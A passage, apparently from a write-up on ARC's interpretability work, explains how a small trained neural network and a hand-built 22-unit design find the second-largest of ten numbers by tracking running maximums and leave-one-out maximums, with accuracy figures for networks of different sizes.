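where the right-hand sides use the old values. Unit 2 therefore holds the largest number up to the previous step, or zero if all were negative, and unit 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. For the list 3, 7, 5, the pair goes from (0, 3) to (3, 4) and then to (7, 0), and its sum is always the largest number so far.

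Three more units build on these two to find the largest number with one item left out. This is useful because leaving out the largest number gives the second-largest. In the list 4, 7, 1, 5, leaving out each number in turn gives maximums of 7, 5, 7 and 7, and the one that differs, 5, is the second-largest number. The trained network has only some of these "leave-one-out" maximums in a recognisable form. ARC's hand-built version computes all ten with 22 units.

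The other 11 units of the trained network are more densely connected, and ARC has not been able to match most of the trained units to units in its own design. The trained network may use a more compact but less exact method for the rest of the task.

For ten numbers, 22 units are enough for 99% accuracy and 16 are enough for 95.3%. Smaller networks might reach the same accuracies. A 16-unit network with better weights might reach 99%, just as ARC's hand-chosen weights improved on the trained network for three numbers.
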